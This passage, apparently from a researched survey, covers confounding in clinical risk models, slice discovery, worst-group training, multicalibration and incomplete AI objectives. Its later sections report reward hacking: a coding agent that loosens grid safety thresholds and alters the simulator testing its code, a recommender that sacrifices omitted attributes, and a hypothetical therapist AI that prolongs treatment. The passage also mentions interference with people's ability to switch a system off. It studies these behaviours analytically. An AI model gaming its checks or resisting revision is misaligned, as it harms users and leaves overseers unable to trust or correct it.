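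The objection applies equally to the models that causal methods would replace. Anyone who reads an ordinary score as the risk without treatment assumes that past treatment made little difference to the average outcome of similar people. A developer who trains only on untreated people assumes that doctors chose whom to treat using only recorded facts. Nobody can confirm either assumption from the records, and in the pneumonia case doctors had good reason to think the first was false. Choosing Γ = 1 by default is also a guess. The experiments do not show whether it is a bad one, because the robust scores did worse than non-robust ones when there was no hidden confounding and better when there was a lot.

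Random assignment avoids the problem because the choice of treatment cannot depend on what a doctor saw. Van Geloven and colleagues describe randomised trials as the only setting in which purely predictive methods may give correct risks under each treatment. But trials are often small, exclude many kinds of patient and are less useful when participants stop taking the treatment. Many would also be unethical, such as a trial that sent home a random half of a hospital's pneumonia patients with asthma to measure how many died.

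For those patients, weighting would not help either. It requires that everyone had some chance of going untreated, and van Geloven and colleagues describe the pneumonia model as one for patients already in hospital. If the data include no asthma patients whom doctors sent home, there is no one to weight more heavily, whatever the value of Γ, and the estimate of how asthma patients would fare at home has to come from medical knowledge about asthma.

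## The case for protecting groups without knowing the cause

Measuring a missing variable, changing the target and adjusting for past treatment all require knowing what is missing. Some computer scientists consider this unrealistic, because developers often do not know why a model fails. These researchers propose finding the groups for which the model fails and correcting its predictions for those groups, whatever the cause.

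### Hidden stratification

Much of the motivation came from medical imaging. The label "lung cancer" covers solid and partly solid tumours, in the centre of the lung and at its edges, and a model may detect some of these far better than others. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues call this problem *hidden stratification* in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019). The data contain unrecognised subsets of cases that can affect model performance and patient outcomes.

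Their most worrying example is a neural network that detects collapsed lungs, trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. Its AUC was 0.87, which means it had an 87% chance of ranking a random X-ray with a collapsed lung above a random one without. A radiologist who reviewed the errors noticed that many missed cases had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The AUC was 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a drain and only 0.77 for those without.

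The network had partly learned to recognise the drains used to treat collapsed lungs. Because 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain, the overall figure mostly reflected treated patients, who were in little danger. The network tended to miss untreated collapsed lungs, which can be fatal.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried three ways of finding such subsets. In one, experts list and label the subtypes in advance. Using this method, they found that a hip-fracture model with an AUC of 0.994 caught 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of subtle ones. A model for detecting abnormal limb X-rays had an AUC of 0.91 overall but 0.76 for degenerative joint disease, although the researchers doubt that this gap matters much to patients because the disease is rarely urgent. Labelling in advance protects only against failures that the experts think of.

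Another way is to have an expert review the errors, which is how the radiologist found the chest drains, but a reviewer can easily overlook a rare pattern. A third way is to let an algorithm group similar images and compare error rates between the groups. On the chest X-rays, a simple clustering algorithm produced a high-error cluster in which 17% of cases had a drain and a low-error cluster in which 84% did. On the limb X-rays, the clusters had nearly the same mix of the subtypes the experts had labelled.

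Checking performance by race, sex and age might not reveal these failures. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* examined models that classify regions of mammograms. Even after the researchers accounted for breast density, race and age, the models were more likely to miss abnormalities that appeared as architectural distortion, in which breast tissue looks pulled out of its normal shape. Race was not significantly associated with missed abnormalities. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) also warns that important failures do not always match the characteristics developers have on record.

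### How slice discovery works

Algorithms that search for failing groups are called *slice discovery* methods. A well-known early example is Domino, which Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, designed for images and medical signals. The full procedure has four steps:

1. Embed the cases. A neural network turns each case into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar cases have similar numbers. Domino uses networks trained on images paired with text, which can embed phrases in the same way.
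2. Cluster the cases by their embeddings and by the model's errors.
3. Describe each cluster. Domino averages the embeddings in a cluster, subtracts the average for the cluster's most common class, and picks the phrase that best matches what remains.
4. Test the description. The developer collects new cases that fit it and checks whether the model really does worse on them.

For the second step, Domino assumes that each case belongs to one of several slices and chooses the slices that make the data most probable. It maximises

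Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(Sⱼ) · P(zᵢ | Sⱼ) · [P(yᵢ | Sⱼ) · P(ŷᵢ | Sⱼ)]^γ,

where zᵢ is the embedding of case i, yᵢ its true label, ŷᵢ the model's prediction and Sⱼ a slice. If γ is 0, the algorithm groups cases by resemblance alone. A larger γ favours clusters in which the model makes the same kind of mistake, such as a false alarm, even if the cases look less alike.

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino in 1,235 settings with a known weakness. They created each weakness by making one type of case rare in the training data, adding wrong labels, or introducing a misleading correlation. Domino found 36% of the weak slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. In tests on photographs, its top-ranked phrase correctly named the slice 35% to 41% of the time. Its designers warn that such tools can give developers a false sense of security.

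Many earlier methods clustered cases by the failing model's own internal features, but in Domino's tests on photographs these features worked much worse than embeddings from a separate network. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) offers a reason: developers train networks to ignore variation irrelevant to the task, such as small differences in how an image was taken. If a network has discarded a variable, clustering its features cannot recover the groups that differ in it. The disadvantage was much smaller when the model had learned a misleading correlation, probably because a model that relies on something like a chest drain has to represent it.

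### Newer methods

*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) uses a model that first predicts concepts people understand, such as "medium size" or "lake", and then predicts the label from those concepts alone. CB-SLICE identifies the concepts that contribute most to errors, clusters the misclassified cases by those concepts, and describes each cluster by the concepts that define it.

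On four benchmarks with known weaknesses, the researchers checked the ten most typical cases in the slice that best matched each weakness. With one of their two training methods, 83% to 100% of these cases belonged to the right group, compared with 41% to 86% for Domino.

One benchmark contains landbirds photographed against water, which models often mistake for waterbirds. The background is the usual explanation, but it does not fully explain the errors, because the model classified about 80% of these birds correctly. A method called CB-SLICE linked one cluster of errors to the model wrongly predicting "medium size" for birds beside a lake. About 94% of medium-sized birds in the data were waterbirds, so the lake and the predicted size were together strong evidence for the wrong answer. But CB-SLICE works well only if someone has supplied a complete set of concepts, because it cannot name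 a missing cause that is not among them.

A short text may give little indication of which of a language model's errors belong together, so Zhang, Ijner and colleagues (2025), in *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, have a person help group them. In their example, OpenAI's GPT-5 wrongly answered that Montreal is further north than London. Their algorithm might then select a similar error, such as the model's answer that someone moving from Ulaanbaatar to Paris should go south, and ask a person whether the two belong together. They might, if the model treats cold places as northern. Each answer helps the algorithm choose the next case to ask about.

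The researchers tested this approach on online comments labelled for toxicity, using internal features of Llama 3.1, whose weights are freely available. A few hundred answers were enough to identify comments about women or Christians accurately. Slices based on readers' reactions, such as sadness or disagreement, were harder to identify, probably because their comments share fewer words. The best result for the disagreement slice was 85.8% accuracy from 250 labelled comments out of 12,504. Accuracy is a generous measure here, because a classifier that never assigned any comment to a slice would be right 85% of the time if the slice contained 15% of the comments.

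Information from outside the image can also help find weak groups. In *A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation*, Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026) extended Domino to use radiology reports and the technical data stored with each image, and tested it on chest X-ray classifiers they had trained to have known weaknesses. One classifier had seen few side-view X-rays of patients with enlarged hearts. When the method used only images, 62% of the ten most typical cases in the discovered slice belonged to this group, compared with 91% when it used only technical data, which recorded the view.

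The technical data helped much less when they did not record the cause. In another test, Liu and colleagues mislabelled 30% of the abnormal X-rays taken from the front. With technical data alone, the figure fell to 36%, and more than half of the runs found no valid slice. Combining reports and technical data worked best, at 74%. The word that best distinguished the failing cases was "portable", which seems unrelated to the view but often indicates a particular kind of frontal X-ray. A developer could use this word to find the group without knowing that its labels were wrong.

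### Whether people can use the slices

Most of these tests measure how well an algorithm finds a weakness researchers already know about. In practice, a developer has to look at a cluster of cases, work out what they have in common and decide what to do. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) studied this step with 15 computer science students and a model that recognises objects in photographs.

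Each student saw 12 sets of up to 20 images and, for each set, described a group on which the model seemed to do badly, such as "broccoli on pizza". Some sets came from Domino, some from a similar algorithm called PlaneSpot, and some were random collections of the model's errors. The researchers then collected other images that matched each description. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on these images was at least 20 percentage points below its accuracy for that type of object.

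Among the 136 descriptions with enough matching images, 73% of those for Domino's sets were correct, compared with 49% for PlaneSpot's and 35% for the sets of random errors. Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant. Three students saw each set, and for 75% of the sets from the two algorithms, at least one described a different group from the others.

How well a description fitted the images barely predicted whether it was correct. Descriptions that matched at least 15 of the 20 images were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions based on the two algorithms. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the algorithms favour errors so strongly that they select an unrepresentative part of each group. Suppose a model misses 30% of trains in every kind of weather. An algorithm could still collect 20 snowy photographs in which the model missed the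 train, and a developer might spend months gathering winter images to fix a snow problem that does not exist. The fourth step, testing on new data, is therefore essential.

Some newer methods include a test of this kind. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to propose conditions that might cause failures, such as "bicycle lying on the ground". A second model, which processes images and text, scores how well each object fits the condition. The method keeps a condition only if errors become more likely as the fit improves, since a high error rate alone could come from a badly defined group. Experts defined the failures in the test benchmark, and annotators spent 1,500 hours matching them to images. On this benchmark, 73% of the method's ten most typical cases were right, compared with 63% for the best alternative.

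Even a benchmark built by experts contains only the failures they noticed. *HiBug2* (2025) points out that slice discovery has no standard evaluation and that people may define different slices in the same data. It also reports that repairing a model for one slice improved performance on overlapping slices. An inexact description of a slice can therefore still be useful if it covers enough of the real failures.

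### Worst-group training

Once developers have groups, they can change the training. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so a large group can outweigh a small one. Worst-group training chooses the model parameters θ that solve

min over θ of max over g of E[ℓ(θ; X, Y) | G = g],

where ℓ is the loss on one case and G is the group. In practice, the algorithm repeatedly gives more weight to whichever group currently has the highest loss.

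*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) introduced Group DRO, a widely used version of this approach, and presents it as a way to prepare for the worst possible mixture of the groups. The loss on any mixture is a weighted average of the groups' losses, so the worst mixture consists entirely of the group with the highest loss. A model trained this way should therefore cope if a small group in the training data becomes common later.

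The guarantee applies to the training data. A large neural network can fit almost every training case, including those in the worst group, and still do badly on new cases from that group. In the 2019 paper, Group DRO needed strong regularisation, meaning limits on how closely the network can fit its training data.

Group DRO can produce fairly even results across groups on standard image benchmarks. In figures collected in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026), its accuracy on the bird photographs was 91.4% for the worst group and 93.5% on average. On a chest X-ray benchmark, it was 74.5% for the worst group and 78.9% on average. But Group DRO requires group labels for every training and validation case, and *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes that developers often lack them.

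The protection can also fail when the makeup of a group changes. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) tested this by altering the mix of cases within the smallest group. One leading method's worst-group accuracy fell by about 34.7% on a benchmark of celebrity faces. A group defined by an omitted cause is vulnerable to this because nobody can check whether its makeup has changed.

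### How the choice of groups changes the result

Protecting the groups that show a performance gap can fail, even though it seems natural. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes a chest X-ray model that worked better for one sex than for the other. Rebalancing the training data by sex did not help. Researchers later found that the model used chest drains and heart-monitor wires as signs of disease, and that these were more common in one sex. Balancing the test data for drains and wires removed the gap.

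Alloula and colleagues recreated this situation with handwritten digits, chest X-rays, faces and online comments. In the chest X-ray version, the misleading feature was a pacemaker. Its presence or absence matched the diagnosis in 95% of training cases for one sex and 80% for the other, but only half the time in the test data. They trained models with different groupings. The table shows accuracy for the two groups where a gap had appeared (the two sexes in the X-ray version), averaged over worst-group training and simple rebalancing.

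| Groups used in training | Accuracy in the worse group | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.705 | 0.064 |
| Random groups | 0.693 | 0.075 |
| The groups with the gap | 0.694 | 0.072 |
| Misleading feature and outcome | 0.779 | 0.032 |
| Misleading feature, outcome and the groups with the gap | 0.792 | 0.020 |

Training on the groups with the gap worked no better than training on random groups. These groups did slightly worse than no correction, but the difference is within the variation between runs. Across all methods and datasets, however, training on the groups with the gap reduced overall performance in 10 of 16 experiments. Grouping patients by pacemaker and diagnosis was the best way to close the gap between the sexes.

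To stop the model from relying on the pacemaker, the developer has to weight the training data so that the pacemaker matches the diagnosis half the time. Reweighting the sexes can only bring the match rate to between 80% and 95%. If the developer instead forms four groups from the presence or absence of a pacemaker and of the disease, and weights them equally, the match rate is exactly 50%.

Alloula and colleagues advise developers to leave the model alone if they do not know whether their groups relate to the cause of its errors. This advice is a serious problem for the idea of correcting errors without knowing their cause. However, their experiments cover only misleading correlations, and the researchers knew the cause because they had introduced those correlations themselves. Worst-group training and rebalancing still beat ordinary training even when the researchers assigned up to half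 of the cases to the wrong pacemaker-and-diagnosis group.

### Multicalibration

Multicalibration avoids the choice by protecting a very large number of groups at once. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced it with the example of a lender that gives everyone in a disadvantaged community the same low probability of repaying a loan. If that probability equals the community's average repayment rate, the predictions are calibrated but unfair to members who are likely to repay. Multicalibration rules this out whenever the lender's data can identify those members.

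Let C be a class of groups, such as every group that a short series of yes-or-no questions about the inputs can define. A model f is multicalibrated to within α if

|E[Y − f(X) | X ∈ S, f(X) = v]| ≤ α

for every group S in C and every predicted value v, apart from combinations with very few people. In other words, among members of any group who receive the same prediction, the average residual must be close to zero. The groups can overlap, and nobody has to decide in advance which of them matter.

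A developer can start from any existing model and correct it in a loop:

1. Search for a group and a predicted value where the average residual is larger than α.
2. Add that average residual to the prediction of everyone in the group who has that predicted value.
3. Search again, because the change may have affected other groups that overlap with this one.
4. Stop when no group fails the test.

In the heart condition example, suppose the model predicts 0.24 for everyone, but the data also record breathlessness. The average residual is 0.08 among breathless adults and −0.027 among the rest. The loop adds these residuals to the predictions, giving 0.32 for breathless adults and 0.213 for the rest. These are the best predictions that can be made from breathlessness, so the loop stops.

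The loop must end because each correction makes the model more accurate. Moving the predictions for a share q of the population by their average residual d reduces the mean squared error by qd². In the example, the two corrections together reduce it from 0.1824 to 0.1803. Squared error cannot fall below zero, so the number of corrections of a given size is limited. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues stress that, because these corrections reduce error, multicalibration sacrifices essentially no accuracy, unlike methods that equalise error by making some predictions worse.

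The main drawback is the amount of data required. In their simplest bound, which they go on to improve, the number of cases needed grows with the logarithm of the number of groups, so protecting a million groups takes only twice as many cases as protecting a thousand. But it also grows with the sixth power of 1/γ, where γ is here the share of the population in the smallest protected group, so halving that share multiplies the bound by 64. Small groups, where concentrated error is easiest to overlook, therefore need the most data.

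Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *MCGrad*, describe a version that the technology company Meta uses on hundreds of models. Instead of checking groups one at a time, it trains a set of decision trees whose inputs include the model's current prediction. Each round updates the log-odds F with

F_t(x) = θ_t · [F_{t−1}(x) + h_t(x, f_{t−1}(x))],

where f_{t−1} is the previous round's prediction, h_t is the correction from the trees and θ_t is a scaling factor close to 1. The trees find regions where the predictions are too high or too low. The process stops when another round would increase the loss on data held back from training, and if even the first round would do so, the original model stays as it was.

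In live comparisons at Meta, MCGrad significantly outperformed a standard recalibration method for 24 of 27 models. Across more than 120 other models, it improved the log loss, a measure of the accuracy of predicted probabilities, for 88.7% of them. These results are averages over all users, so they do not measure how much any particular group gained. They show, however, that models in commercial use often fail to use all the information in their inputs, and that multicalibration can improve them.

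Adjusting a finished model's outputs may also work better than retraining it for the worst group. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026) examines models that give a set of possible answers, which should include the right one at a target rate such as 90%. Changing the rule that builds the sets worked better than worst-group training for meeting that target in the worst-served group.

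### When no input reveals the cause

Multicalibration has a limit, which its inventors acknowledge. They judge a model against the best prediction that can be made from the information available to the algorithm, and they aim to prevent unfairness that arises in learning from the data, not unfairness already in the data. In their example, a forecaster predicts an 80% chance of rain in a city on each of ten days, and it rains on eight. The mayor might complain that the forecast was too pessimistic about the two sunny days, but nobody could have picked out those days in advance, so the forecaster could not have given them a better forecast.

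In the data, adults with the unrecorded heart condition can look exactly like the sunny days, even though a doctor could have diagnosed the condition in advance. Suppose no input reveals anything about the condition. Then 10% of the people in any group a developer can compute from the inputs have the condition, and the group's average risk is 0.24. A model that predicts 0.24 for everyone is perfectly multicalibrated over all of these groups, yet its prediction is 0.36 too low for every adult with the condition.

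Slice discovery cannot find the people with the condition either. The model's largest errors are for people who went into hospital, who make up 24% of the population. Only a quarter of them have the condition, because 10% of the population has it and 60% of that group went into hospital. No input separates them from the other three-quarters, so training methods that give extra weight to badly predicted cases would mostly give it to people without the condition.

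Worst-group training could take the condition into account if someone recorded it for the training cases, even if it remained unavailable when the model was in use. The model would still have to make one prediction, c, for everyone. Its expected squared loss would be

- 0.24 + (0.6 − c)² for adults with the condition;
- 0.16 + (0.2 − c)² for everyone else.

The higher of the two losses is smallest when they are equal, which happens at c = 0.5, where both are 0.25. This lowers the loss for adults with the condition from 0.37 to 0.25, but raises the average loss from 0.182 to 0.25.

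This equality has little value. A prediction of 0.5 has a squared loss of 0.25 whether or not the person is admitted, because it is equally far from 0 and 1. The model now underestimates risk by 0.1 for adults with the condition but overestimates it by 0.3 for the other 90%, and it predicts more than twice as many admissions as will occur. A hospital that used these scores to offer extra care still could not tell who needed it.

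### Traces of the cause

Defenders of these methods can reply that the example is extreme, because a missing cause usually affects something that developers record. Chest drains are visible in X-rays, and the word "portable" in the records helped identify mislabeled X-rays. Where such traces exist, an algorithm may reconstruct the groups well enough.

*Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) supports this reply. It tested a form of worst-group training on five tabular benchmarks, using groups estimated by an algorithm. Accuracy for the worst group averaged 72.57%, slightly better than the 71.79% that Group DRO achieved with the true groups. Using the true groups with the same method, which is the more informative comparison, raised accuracy by only about one percentage point, to 73.66%.

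A trace helps more when it is more strongly correlated with the cause. Suppose a wearable device warns 90% of adults with the heart condition and 5% of those without it. Two-thirds of the adults it warns have the condition, so the best risk prediction is 0.467 for adults who get a warning and 0.205 for everyone else. A model that makes these predictions underestimates risk for adults with the condition by 0.16 on average, instead of 0.36. Multicalibration would produce this improvement if the original model had ignored the warnings.

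As with breathlessness, though, the error grows for the people whom the trace misses, who are one in ten adults with the condition. The prediction for them is now 0.395 too low.

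## The case for revising incomplete objectives

A risk score affects people only through the decisions someone makes with it. Other systems act directly, such as a recommender that chooses which posts a person sees. Such a system has an objective, a numerical measure of success that it is built to maximize. If the objective leaves out something that matters, the system may sacrifice it to raise that measure, because the loss itself is not counted.

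Some researchers conclude that no fixed objective is safe to optimise indefinitely, because nobody can list everything that matters in advance. Every objective is therefore a proxy objective, and people have to keep revising it while the system is in use. A proxy target such as health cost produces wrong scores, but a proxy objective also determines how the system acts.

### Paying for what can be measured

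Economists first studied this problem in people. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses proposals to pay teachers according to students' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication skills, which the tests did not measure. Factory workers paid by the piece may likewise sacrifice quality for quantity, or take less care of shared machines.

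In their model, a teacher divides effort between basic skills, which a test measures, and higher-order thinking, which nothing measures. If the test is exact and the teacher does some of both, the best bonus for each unit of measured effort is

B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂).

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the school of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂, which comes from the teacher's costs, is how much unmeasured effort the teacher drops for each extra unit of measured effort. Suppose B₁ and B₂ are both 1. If the teacher drops half a unit, the best bonus is 0.5. If teaching basic skills makes the other task easier, so that the teacher adds half a unit, the best bonus is 1.5.

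Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove that a fixed wage is best when a measured task and an unmeasured one compete for the worker's attention and the job is worthless without the unmeasured task. They use this to explain why home remodelling contracts rarely reward finishing on time. Commercial construction contracts often do, because commercial buyers can specify and monitor quality more easily.

A fixed wage works because people will do some work without a bonus and divide their time as their employer asks. An algorithm trained only to maximise a score has no tendency to do what the score omits, so its designers cannot solve the problem by removing the reward.

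### What happens to an omitted attribute

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, apply the economists' idea to AI. They describe the state of the world by L attributes, s₁ to s_L, each of which a person values. The model has four parts:

- The person's utility, U(s), increases with every attribute.
- A resource constraint, C(s) ≤ 0, limits which states are possible. C also increases with every attribute, so the world cannot have unlimited amounts of everything.
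- Each attribute has a lower bound, bᵢ.
- The system receives a proxy objective that increases with each of the J attributes it lists, where J is less than L. The system changes the state gradually, within the constraint, until the proxy objective is as high as it can go.

By their Theorem 1, if this process settles at some state, every omitted attribute is at its lower bound there. If one were still above its bound, the system could reduce it slightly and spend the freed resources on a listed attribute. That would raise the proxy objective, so the process could not have settled. The argument holds for any proxy objective of this kind, however well the designers chose its attributes.

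The theorem does not imply that the person ends up worse off, because the gains in the listed attributes may outweigh the losses.

### A recommender with two missing attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a recommender that has four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four attributes, and the sum of their squares can be at most 100, which represents the limits of users' attention and screen space. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the objective because the other two are harder to measure.

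Suppose the recommender starts at (2, 2, 6, 6), with high diversity and well-being, and no attribute can fall below zero. The squares add up to 80, so some resources are unused. The table shows a system that uses up these spare resources first, then cuts diversity and well-being equally.

| Stage | State | Proxy objective | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (2, 2, 6, 6) | 4 | 16 |
| Spare resources used up | (3.74, 3.74, 6, 6) | 7.5 | 19.5 |
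| Best possible state | (5, 5, 5, 5) | 10 | 20 |
| Back to the starting utility | (7, 7, 1, 1) | 14 | 16 |
| End | (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimizing the incomplete objective helps for much of the process, raising true utility from 16 to 20, but then true utility falls while the proxy objective keeps rising. The trade is worst at the end, when the system gives up the last 2 units of diversity and well-being to gain 0.14 units of revenue and engagement. A developer who watched only the proxy objective would see slow but steady improvement.

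Whether the person ends up better off also depends on the starting state. If the same system started from (2, 2, 2, 2), worth 8, it would end in the same state, worth 14.1, and the person would be better off overall.

### When the loss has no limit

The loss in this example is bounded. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell present their version as meeting the conditions for an unbounded loss, but when resource use is a sum of squares, pushing an attribute below zero uses up resources instead of freeing them, so the system gains nothing by making diversity negative.

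Their Theorem 2 concerns cases where an omitted attribute can keep falling. It requires that, for every level of utility u, the set of states that are both possible and worth at least u is compact. Roughly, if the world changes far enough in any direction, the resulting state is either impossible or worth less than u. Under this condition, for any u, optimising any incomplete objective eventually brings utility to u or below, provided the lower bound of an omitted attribute is low enough.

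In the proof, the set of possible states worth at least u is compact, so one of them has the highest proxy score. From that state, the system can reduce an omitted attribute a little further and use the freed resources to increase a listed one, which gives a higher score than any state worth at least u. A system that keeps raising its score must therefore end up in states worth less than u. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the converse, that without compactness there is no such guarantee.

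Two examples show what the condition excludes. Suppose the objective lists attribute x and omits attribute y, and x + y can be at most 0. If utility is x + y, giving up a unit of y allows one more unit of x, which is worth the same, so the system can shift resources from y to x forever without doing harm. Now let utility be −2⁻ˣ − 2⁻ʸ, so each added unit of an attribute is worth less than the last. Utility is −2 at the starting state (0, 0). It falls to about −32 after the system moves 5 units from y to x, and to about −1,024 after it moves 10. Diminishing returns are common, so the condition is plausible, but few things that people care about can get worse without limit.

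### If the attributes are different groups' interests

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model one person's utility and leave combining several people's preferences to later work. But their mathematics does not depend on what the attributes are. If each attribute is a different group's interest, their theorem implies that the loss falls on whichever groups the objective leaves out, though they do not draw this inference themselves.

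In the recommender example, the total falls by only 12%, from 16 to 14.1. If the four numbers measured how well the system served four groups, the first two groups would each go from 2 to 7.07, and the two omitted groups would each go from 6 to 0. If all four groups started at 2, the total would rise by 77%, and an evaluation based on the average would count this as a success even though the omitted groups would still lose everything.

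Designers rarely leave out a whole group on purpose. More often, they omit something that matters more to one group than to others. The clinic scheduling system described earlier, for example, omits travel. Once it has made the easy reductions in waiting time, each further minute it saves may mean a longer journey for patients without a car.

### How far the assumptions hold

Theorem 1 describes a system that has finished optimising. In the recommender example, true utility stays at or above its starting level until the proxy objective reaches 99% of its maximum, so a system that stopped a little early would do no overall harm. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, model partial optimisation of this kind. Their AI agent behaves as if it gave each attribute the weight

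- λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ if the evaluation covers the attribute;
- (1 − λ)wᵢ if it does not.

Here wᵢ is the attribute's true importance, rᵢ is its weight in the evaluation, and λ, between 0 and 1, is how strongly the evaluation drives the agent's behaviour. They prove that attributes outside the evaluation never get more effort than they should, and generally get less.

The size of the loss depends on λ. The recommender fits Wang and Huang's model if the effort spent on each attribute equals the square of that attribute's value and both kinds of weight are 1. With λ at 0.5, the system ends near (6.3, 6.3, 3.2, 3.2), worth 19.0, which is better than the start. With λ at 0.9, it ends near (7.0, 7.0, 0.7, 0.7), worth 15.5. The distortion, which Wang and Huang call inevitable, is harmful overall in this example only when the evaluation dominates.

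The theorem also assumes that reducing an omitted attribute always frees resources for a listed one. A feed fits this assumption well because every post displaces another. But laws and internal rules can prevent the shift by raising the lower bound on omitted attributes. If a rule kept diversity and well-being at 4 or more, the recommender would end near (5.8, 5.8, 4, 4), worth 19.7. Setting such a minimum requires someone to name and measure the attribute, but not to decide exactly how much it is worth.

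Finally, in the model, the system can reduce an omitted attribute without affecting any listed one. Often the two are connected, as when teaching basic skills also helps students think. Wang and Huang note that such connections weaken the distortion but remove it only if they are perfect. Their strength is an empirical question and may differ between groups.

### Limits on impact and periodic revision

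One remedy is to forbid the system from changing anything its objective omits. If the omitted attributes stay at their starting levels, and the proxy objective scores the listed ones correctly given those levels, every gain in the proxy objective is an equal gain in true utility. In the example, the recommender would stop at (3.74, 3.74, 6, 6), with a utility of 19.5.

Designers would have to protect many attributes that they may not be able to name. Researchers have tried to limit a system's overall effect on the world instead, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect this to remain hard to do reliably. A limit on impact also preserves existing faults, such as poor service to a group that the objective omits.

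The other remedy is to revise the objective at regular intervals. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's *sensitivity* as the utility gained per unit of resources spent on it,

(∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ).

In the recommender example, the sensitivity to attribute i is 1/(2sᵢ). At the start, this is 1/4 for revenue and engagement quality and 1/12 for diversity and well-being, so the designers were right to list the first two. All four sensitivities are equal at (5, 5, 5, 5). At (7, 7, 1, 1), the sensitivity is 1/2 for diversity and well-being and only 1/14 for revenue and engagement quality. The designers' mistake was to keep the same objective as the sensitivities changed.

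Theorem 3 states that if the proxy objective lists the most sensitive attributes, small increases in it also increase true utility. People can therefore let the system run briefly, check the sensitivities, revise the list and continue. This guarantee has several requirements:

- People can observe every attribute, including those that the objective omits, and know how much each one matters.
- The system does not waste resources. Otherwise it could destroy a great deal of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in a listed one, and the only safe choice would be to switch it off at once.
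- The system changes the world slowly compared with the time between revisions.
- The system does not interfere with people's ability to revise the objective or switch it off.

Combining the two remedies gives the strongest result. If each revision lists the most and least sensitive attributes and the system holds the rest constant, the process converges on the best possible state. But designers would have to meet the requirements of both.

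The most serious obstacle to correcting concentrated harm through revision is that someone must first observe the attributes the objective omitted. If nobody records the journeys of patients without a car, the people revising a scheduling system may see only shorter waits, and they could revise it many times without correcting the problem.

### Means mistaken for ends

An objective can also fail by rewarding a step towards a goal as if it were the goal, leaving out the reason the step matters. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows how badly this can turn out, using a system that moves between three states. In the ordinary state it receives no reward, and each attempt to leave has a small probability of success. A successful attempt takes it to an intermediate state, where the reward is −1. From there it can move to the goal, which gives a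 large reward and returns it to the ordinary state.

Suppose the chance of leaving the ordinary state is 1% and reaching the goal is worth 100 points. A system that always moves on averages 0.97 points per step. Now suppose the objective wrongly gives 5 points for the intermediate state, because people like to see progress. Staying there scores 5 per step, compared with an average of about 1.03 for moving on. The system therefore stays and never reaches the goal, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible. Any reward for the intermediate state above about 0.99, or 1% of the reward for the goal, would have the same effect.

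Marklund and colleagues think two features of the example make a setting vulnerable. The system can only rarely reach the states with high reward, and it can easily stay in a state that is useful as a step but has little reward of its own. Objectives learned from human choices can contain the error of rewarding a step for its own sake, since people often choose something for what it leads to. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, a system with a learned objective climbed a ladder on the way to a key and stayed at the top.

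The error could also matter outside games, as in the hypothetical case of an AI therapist. Therapists treat obsessive-compulsive disorder by asking patients to resist a compulsion for longer and longer periods. A system rewarded for each short success might repeat the easy exercise indefinitely, because a cured patient would stop producing rewards. The provider could correct this once it noticed, but the system might then settle on another intermediate step. Marklund and colleagues would prefer a general solution over correcting each problem as it appears. Their theorem covers only the three-state example, and they leave a more general theorem to future work.

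### How much a safe objective must contain

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information designers would have to provide to make a fixed objective safe. They consider objectives that depend only on outcomes, not on the actions that lead to them. In one example, a coding agent manages an electricity grid and scores well when there are few outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them. It also alters the simulator that tests its code, and the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows.

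Their main theorem gives a minimum for the information about people's true preferences, in bits, that a safe objective must contain:

(1/p) × [v log₂(v/q) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − q))].

Here v is the lowest acceptable average reward, and q is roughly the average reward from optimising an arbitrary objective. The bracketed term grows as safe outcomes become rarer. The probability p is the best chance a capable system has of bringing about any particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. If p is small, most outcomes will be unattainable, so the objective must identify many safe alternatives.

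Whether the minimum is prohibitive depends on v, q and p. If v is 0.5, q is 0.01 and p is one in a billion, the minimum is about 2.3 billion bits, or 290 megabytes, which is far less than the text used to train a large language model. Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one outcome for the coding agent could take terabytes, and that a safe objective might need millions or billions of outcomes. Requirements that large would follow only if safe outcomes were extraordinarily rare.

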